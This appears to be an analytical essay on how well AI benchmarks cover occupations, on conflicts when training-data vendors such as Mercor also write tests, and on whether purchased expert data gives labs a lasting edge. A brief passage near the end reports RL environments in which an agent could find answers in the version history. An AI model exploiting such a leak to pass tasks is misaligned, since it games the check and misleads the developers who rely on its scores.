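Better test questions about software and corporate law do not measure how well a model would do other jobs. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 tests with a US government list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. An AI judge matched each test prompt to the tasks it resembled. Only 924 tasks (4.9%), in 208 occupations, had at least five matching prompts. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

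The tests cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 in the main healthcare group. They include much of lawyers' work but almost none of the work of legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could affect those jobs about as much.

These figures understate coverage. Mercor left out tests that models have nearly mastered and tests that require only answers or advice, and it capped the number of tests from each field. It also acknowledges that its list is incomplete. Many of the missing tasks are physical, so a test on a computer could not cover them.

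But five prompts is a low standard. If a model's true pass rate on a task is 50%, an estimate from five prompts has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Prompts can also be very similar. The 140 contract-negotiation tasks in RedlineBench, from the vendor micro1 and the legal company Crosby, come from only three negotiations. A model could do well on all of them and still mishandle the clinics' termination fee.

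Five prompts for each of the 17,873 uncovered tasks, about 89,000 in all, would cost $179 million at $2,000 per prompt, which the leading labs could afford between them. A hundred prompts per task, enough to reduce the standard error to five points, would cost about $3.6 billion. Nobody needs to measure every task separately, since many use the same skills, but testing is clearly short of prompts. More prompts about uncovered jobs would be valuable even if they were no better than today's, and would add much more than another thousand coding problems.

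### When the seller of training data also writes the test

Mercor profits if labs believe their models need more expert data, and its map and tests both support that belief. Foody made a similar argument when he announced Mercor's new funding, writing that more than 800 American occupations involve work that nobody has evaluated models on. The page that lists Mercor's test results also advertises more than 50,000 training tasks, and Mercor's customers include the labs whose models it ranks.

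The conflict is clearest where Mercor sells training data for its own test, APEX-Agents, because a lab could pay Mercor to improve its position in a ranking that Mercor publishes. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports that training on 874 Mercor tasks nearly doubled an open model's score on the test. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-4.7 reached the top of the test's corporate law ranking after training on almost 2,000 such tasks.

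Mercor's main safeguard is that the training set and the test share no tasks or worlds. This prevents simple memorisation, but the same network of experts wrote both, so the model may still learn what Mercor's rubrics tend to reward. *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026) addresses this concern by reporting how the trained GLM-4.7 did on other tests. It gained 5.7 points on APEX-1 and also improved on GDPval and Toolathlon, neither of which Mercor created. The model therefore learned more than how to pass one test. Showing that Mercor's data is better than a rival's would require training the same model on each and comparing the results on a test that neither company wrote.

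Mercor has also extended well-known tests with new tasks, on which leading models usually score lower. Claude Fable 5 scored 78.7% on 50 new problems for SWE-bench Verified, compared with 95.9% on the original 500. It is more likely that Fable had already seen some of the original problems than that the new ones are harder, though 50 problems are too few to be sure. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 77.8% on the original problems and 78.7% on the new ones, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored about 83% on both. Mercor sells training data, so it might have a reason to make models look weak, but models scored higher on its additions to HLE than on the original.

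Mercor's publication of the hedging problem also counts in its favour, as do the high scores models now get on its tests, since a company that wanted models to look inadequate could have kept the tests harder. Mercor is less clear about how open its tests are. Its *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* calls the entire APEX-Agents dataset open source but also says the full task set stays private to keep it out of training. Vidgen and colleagues released all 480 original tasks with their rubrics and model answers, so developers have been able to train on them since January.

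Other test makers have similar conflicts. Scale AI sells training data and helped create HLE. Surge wrote GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents that makes up 5% of Artificial Analysis' index. Cognition sells coding agents. OpenAI published GDPval and competes on it, although a rival's model came first at the time of publication.

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private tests in September to prevent gaming. Privacy keeps questions out of training data, but it also makes errors harder to find. FutureHouse and OpenAI could audit HLE and SWE-bench Verified because the questions were public. The owner of a private test could publish a random tenth of its tasks each year for outsiders to check, then replace them. That would work for a test with thousands of questions, but less well for FrontierCode 2.0, which would release only 13 tasks. If a tenth of the whole set were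 faulty, there would be a one-in-four chance that none of the 13 would be.

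## Is data a commodity or a lasting advantage for a lab?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all buy expert data from Mercor, and The Information reports that newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines do too. A set of contract tasks could probably teach one customer's model the same things it teaches another's. Yet some researchers think data explains most of the difference between models. Both could be true, because data can determine how good a model is even if it isn't hard for rivals to get.

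### The case that data sets models apart

James Betker wrote *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023) after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. He had noticed that almost any design trained on the same dataset produced similar results, given enough parameters and training time. In image generation, two quite different network designs produced the same pictures, as did two different methods, one that gradually removes noise from a whole image and one that builds it piece by piece. Betker concluded that the dataset alone determines how a model behaves, so “ChatGPT” and “Claude” are really names for datasets, and everything else is a way to use computing power efficiently to approximate the dataset.

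The essay is short and contains no measurements. Its conclusion depends on having enough parameters and training time, which many developers cannot afford. Betker also doesn't discuss who can obtain the data. If the conclusion is right, a lab should guard its dataset closely, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power could reproduce the model.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues more broadly in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data makes up a large part of "algorithmic progress", the term forecasters usually use for all AI progress that doesn't come from growth in computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "a bit of a misnomer", since it includes better data. By Millidge's count, only a few recent changes in method have had a large effect. The main ones are RL on tasks with checkable answers and an extra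 training stage between pretraining and post-training, and both depend on the right datasets.

Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training set-up. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's data, which is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks people test models on. He compares the models to two equally talented children taking an exam, one raised in the jungle and the other tutored for the exam since birth. The tutored child does far better but may know less about the jungle, just as Llama 2 has probably memorized more obscure forum posts from 2008 than Qwen3 has. Millidge says the tutoring includes questions, answers and reasoning written by doctors, PhDs and other experts, who have been paid billions of dollars for this work.

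Millidge describes his case as "theoretically just vibes" and proposed testing it by training old and new model recipes on old and new data. Patel and Han later ran a similar test at small scale, and the results supported his case. Better data improved efficiency by a factor of 1.51 a year, compared with 1.24 for better recipes. The balance may differ at the frontier because small experiments would largely miss innovations that help more as computing grows. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to such innovations. Patel and Han also credit model research with making huge training runs possible.

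For a lab that wants a lead, however, a more basic limitation of the experiment is that every dataset in it was public, and most were different selections from the same archive of web pages. The best evidence that data drives progress therefore concerns data that any developer can download. Qwen3 is a similar case because rivals can also generate synthetic data, which Millidge says makes up much of the specialised material in such models.

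Edwin Chen, who founded Surge AI because he had struggled to get good labels, has a commercial interest in the same view. He charges a premium, so he earns more if labs believe that quality matters this much and that good data is scarce. But Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates that about a dozen frontier labs drive the company's growth, so he would lose most of his customers if only one lab could have good data.

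### The case that data is a commodity

The simplest argument against a lasting advantage is that labs share suppliers and anyone can buy many of the datasets, so buying them gives no lab a lead. Palazzolo writes in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that data start-ups seem to lack "any sort of long-term defensible moat", and that some labs, including Anthropic, have tried many of them. She adds in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that vendors have been important but "not absolutely crucial", since customers have cut their spending from time to time.

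A rival can also get some of the benefit of data it never bought. For example, if a lab spent $4 million on 2,000 contract tasks and released a model trained on them, a competitor could send that model 100,000 contract questions and get back answers of 2,000 tokens each. At $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $3,000. The competitor would not get the tasks or the graders, but it could train on examples of the behaviour they produced. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers Moonshot AI, MiniMax and DeepSeek of distilling Claude on a large scale, and that OpenAI has raised similar concerns with a congressional committee.

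Distillation shortens a lead but does not remove it. A competitor can start only once the model is available, and by the time it finishes, the lab may have a better one. Labs can also limit what users see or block accounts that appear to be copying the model. In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that the American government and American labs were clamping down on tactics Chinese developers had long relied on.

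Buying stolen data can also cost far less than making it. Kannegieter reports that the data stolen from Mercor was allegedly on sale, non-exclusively, for $1 million, less than Mercor was paying its contractors each day. He sees specialised data as a vanishing advantage for American labs and concludes that access to computing power will matter more in the long run. The comparison may overstate the savings, because it is unclear how much of the stolen material was training data and how much was contractors' personal files.

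In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In chess, for example, programs that searched through enormous numbers of moves beat programs designed around how strong players think. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, a pseudonymous writer called roon said that researchers used to obsess over clean datasets until many realised that "data scale trumps most other priorities".

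Paying experts to write down how they work looks like the kind of effort Sutton expects to fail. Millidge compares the practice to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers turned specialists' knowledge into rules. He thinks covering every human skill this way would be very slow and expensive, and that the need for so much expert data is a reason to expect human-level AI somewhat later. If someone found a method that learned from far fewer examples, a lab's stock of purchased data would lose much of its value.

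Sutton's argument applies better to demonstrations than to RL tasks. In an RL task, the expert specifies the goal and how to recognise success, and the model uses compute to work out how to reach it. A good task therefore helps a lab use more compute. Sutton was also describing what happens over decades, and a lab that needs a better model within months may reasonably pay for knowledge that a general method will eventually make unnecessary.

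### American vendors and Chinese labs

Chinese labs can buy expert data from American vendors but have only limited access to the most advanced chips. If purchased data were enough to reach the frontier, they should be able to get there.

*The $500M Side Door*, an article in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, summarises a Forbes report from August 2026. Sales teams from the largest American data companies had gone to a machine-learning conference in Seoul expecting to meet their usual American customers, and found Chinese labs seeking specific kinds of data. Tencent wanted data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese labs spend roughly $500 million a year with American vendors.

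The evidence for that figure is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. Two entrepreneurs in the data business gave it to Forbes, basing it on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance rather than on any company's accounts. It covers data labelling in general, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments. By September, a Lawfare article was giving the figure as "over $500 million".

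The known sales of individual vendors account for only a small part of the total. Forbes reported that Chinese labs supplied about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter, or roughly $7 million, which is $28 million a year at that rate. AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. If AfterQuery's sales were close to that minimum, other vendors would have to sell Chinese labs more than $400 million a year to make up the total. Surge could account for much of this, but it does not disclose its customers. According to EconoTimes, an investigation by the newsletter ChinaTalk connected nine vendors, including Surge, Turing and Invisible, with work for Chinese labs, though the strength of the evidence varied.

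In December, the head of micro1 and a founder of Scale AI publicly criticised Mercor for selling to Chinese customers, according to Kulikova (2026), in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's Foody confirmed that it has such customers but said they bring in less than 1% of revenue, and he denied that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both micro1 and Scale compete with Mercor, but Scale did turn down a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds, while its rivals kept selling.

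Even if the $500 million is right, it averages only $83 million per Chinese lab. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimates that each leading American lab spends roughly $1 billion a year, about twelve times as much. Chinese labs have therefore bought less data from these vendors, and they also have fewer advanced chips, so their lag does not show which shortage matters more.

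Some evidence suggests that the purchases helped. Analysts at SemiAnalysis believe that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played a major role in improving the labs' Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6 models. Roko's Basilisk reports that on coding tests, Moonshot's later Kimi K3 beats models just below the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. Mercor also trained a Chinese model, one of Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 models, on 1,928 of its own tasks, and the model's pass rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. At $2,000 each, the training tasks would have cost $3.9 million, which many companies outside the frontier labs can afford.

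Meta is a better test case than any Chinese lab because it can buy as many chips as supply allows. It has bought data from Surge and Mercor and owns almost half of Scale, yet no Meta model had the top score on any of Mercor's three tests in November. This suggests that plenty of computing power and access to the same vendors do not guarantee a leading model, though Meta's record may reflect other problems, such as the revolt among its engineers.

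The Lawfare article calls high-quality data the scarcest ingredient of AI training and argues that the United States should restrict its sale to Chinese labs. Sean Cai, a data consultant, told Forbes that a ban would hurt American open-source developers, because only the two or three richest labs could build their own expert networks. Chinese regulators have reportedly discussed limits on training data leaving China.

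A ban would also give Chinese vendors more customers. According to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance run platforms called Siriser and Xpert that pay teachers, engineers, architects and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan (roughly $14 to $70) per task. A task can take hours, and the platforms keep broad rights to reuse the work. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration called for more industry experts to take part in annotation. Kannegieter lists other Chinese suppliers, including Dataocean AI and Datatang.

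Finding the professionals seems easier than checking the results. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, write that in two thirds of the RL environments Xiaomi released for its MiMo v2.6 model, an agent could find the answer in the version history, the record of earlier changes to the code. They want to audit environments for Chinese labs, so they benefit if labs worry about this, but American vendors have had similar trouble. Mercor apparently still sees room for its own products. Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win customers that include Chinese developers.

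### Data budgets and computing budgets

Labs spend far more on computing than on data. Hovde's September 2025 figure of $1 billion per lab is about 5% of the estimated $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026. OpenAI's data spending has probably grown since 2025. Vendors' combined revenue of about $6 billion leaves room for perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion from each of the largest labs, so OpenAI may spend 5% to 11% as much on vendors' data as on research computing. Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion a year on RL environments alone. If Anthropic's research computing cost $10 billion, that would be more than 10% as much.

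Data can be more than a tenth as important as computing despite these shares. Suppose the first $1 billion a lab spends on data raises its model's score by ten points and the second raises it by half a point, while every $1 billion of computing raises it by one. With $20 billion to spend, the lab should put $1 billion into data and $19 billion into computing. Data then takes only 5% of the budget, even though that first billion was the lab's best purchase. A sensible lab shifts money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each raises the score by about the same amount. The shares therefore reflect how quickly the returns on each input fall, and they don't measure how much worse the model would be without that input.

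Data and computing are also partly complements, meaning each is worth more when there is more of the other. If an RL task costs $200 and needs $3,800 of computing to train on, data again makes up 5% of the total. Halving the number of tasks would save the lab 2.5% of its budget but leave half of its computing unused. Real training is more flexible, since the lab could train the model longer on the remaining tasks, as the Olmo 3 team did with good results, until the model had mastered them.

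A lab's data budget leaves out some of its spending on data. Web text costs little to collect, work by the lab's own staff counts as salaries, and synthetic data counts as computing. If a lab switched from paying lawyers to generating tasks, its data budget would shrink even if it trained on more data than before.

A company that wants to match a leading lab can raise $1 billion for data much more easily than $19 billion for computing. It would also need chips, which are in short supply and, for Chinese buyers, subject to export controls. Data could therefore be extremely valuable to a lab and still do less than computing to keep rivals out. Millidge guesses that data spending may be growing as fast as computing spending, by a factor of three or four a year. If so, rivals will have to raise more for data each year, but computing will remain the larger obstacle.

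### What margins and entry suggest

The market's history mostly suggests that competitors can copy what a vendor offers. If they could not, the vendor could keep charging well above the cost of finding, paying and managing experts. Newcomers would grow slowly because labs would not want their inferior data, and labs would rarely leave. Instead, Handshake and micro1 each reached annual revenue in the hundreds of millions within about two years of starting to sell to labs, and Google, OpenAI and Meta have all dropped or suspended a major vendor.

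Gross margins are harder to interpret. Mercor's is 33%, while software companies often keep 70% or more, but any company that pays most of its revenue to workers will have a low gross margin, even if its own contribution is hard to copy. Profit after all expenses would be a better measure, but little is known about it. Mercor made a small profit of $6 million in the first half of 2025, while spending heavily on growth.

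Surge is the best evidence that a vendor can have something competitors can't easily copy. Sacra estimates that it has about 130 full-time employees and 50,000 contractors, and reports that it has been profitable since launch. Its 2024 revenue was over $9 million per employee. Even if it kept only 27% after paying contractors, as Mercor did in 2025, it would have had about $2.5 million per employee for salaries, other costs and profit. A company would struggle to earn that year after year if anyone could do the same work.

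Surge's advantage may simply be a good reputation. Since a small pilot reveals little about a vendor, a lab may pay extra for one whose earlier work improved the lab's models. Such a reputation takes years to build, but it belongs to Surge, and any lab willing to pay can benefit from it.

A vendor's rising margin can be a sign that data is becoming more of a commodity. If a dataset costs $1 million to make and one lab buys it for $1.5 million, the vendor's margin is 33%. If two more labs then buy it for $750,000 each, the vendor's revenue rises to $3 million and its margin to 67%, but all three labs now have the same data. Roko's Basilisk reports that vendors make their best margins on resold datasets.

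The record therefore suggests that most vendors are replaceable, with a partial exception for the most trusted, though their product can still be important. When suppliers compete hard, customers can buy a valuable input at close to what it costs to make, so they get most of the benefit. However, demand has grown so fast that newcomers could sell nearly everything they made without being as good as Surge. A year in which labs cut their budgets would be a better test, because they would have to decide which vendors to keep.

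If a lab had unique data about a profession, its models should stay ahead in that profession through several releases, even against rivals with similar computing power. Rankings on professional tests are only weak evidence of such a lead. Anthropic led GDPval in both the original study and Mercor's November 2026 run, and Google led APEX-Agents in both January and November. But on APEX-1, Google overtook OpenAI within a year. Changes in scoring make some of these comparisons rough, and a lasting lead could also come from better training methods.

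### What to order, user data and in-house work

A lab might get an advantage from knowing what data to order, even if every lab can order it. According to OODA Loop, customers turned away from Scale because they feared revealing their research priorities to Meta. A rival that obtained a thousand of a lab's finished tasks could train on them once, but if it also knew why the lab had ordered them, it could order more and better ones.

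Roko's Basilisk similarly argues that the most valuable parts of an accounting dataset are the choice of problems and the grading rules, more than the finished spreadsheets. Labs work these out through long and expensive internal arguments. Vendors then learn the methods from custom projects and reuse them in standard datasets for several buyers. A Chinese lab that buys one may save months of trial and error.

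Knowing what to order is therefore a temporary advantage. A lab might spend two months finding out why its model negotiates badly and another three getting tasks that fix the problem. If a vendor starts selling similar tasks about six months later, the lab loses its lead in negotiation. To stay ahead, it has to find new weaknesses at least as fast as vendors sell fixes for old ones.

Some of this knowledge is hard for a vendor to pass on. A task's difficulty depends on the model, so each lab has to study its own model's failures. It also has to check the tasks it receives. CMLKevin and Sun say that Chinese labs assign too few people to finding faulty environments, partly because project leads want senior researchers working on capabilities. Two labs could buy the same 400 tasks and get different results because only one noticed that the answers were in the version history.

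User data is harder for rivals to obtain than anything a vendor sells. *Feeding the machine* reports that Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool, has noted that its users produce the kind of data that labs pay for, and that OpenAI and xAI were interested in buying it. As a rough illustration, if users ran a million coding sessions a day and one in a thousand yielded a usable task, the company would collect 1,000 tasks a day. Buying that many at $2,000 each would cost $730 million a year.

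User data can also reinforce a lead, since a better product attracts more users, who produce more data. But a company has to turn raw sessions into tasks with reliable graders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have many users, so the advantage is probably greatest over developers without a popular product. Even the leaders may have very different data, since a lab whose customers are mostly programmers will learn much more about debugging than about termination fees.

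A lab's in-house data is probably hardest for rivals to match in AI research itself. A vendor can hire lawyers who have negotiated hundreds of contracts, but few people outside the frontier labs have managed a large training run or worked out why one failed. The labs' own code, experiment logs and failed runs show how to do this, and no lab has reason to sell them to a competitor. Researchers who change jobs take some of this knowledge with them but cannot legally take the logs.
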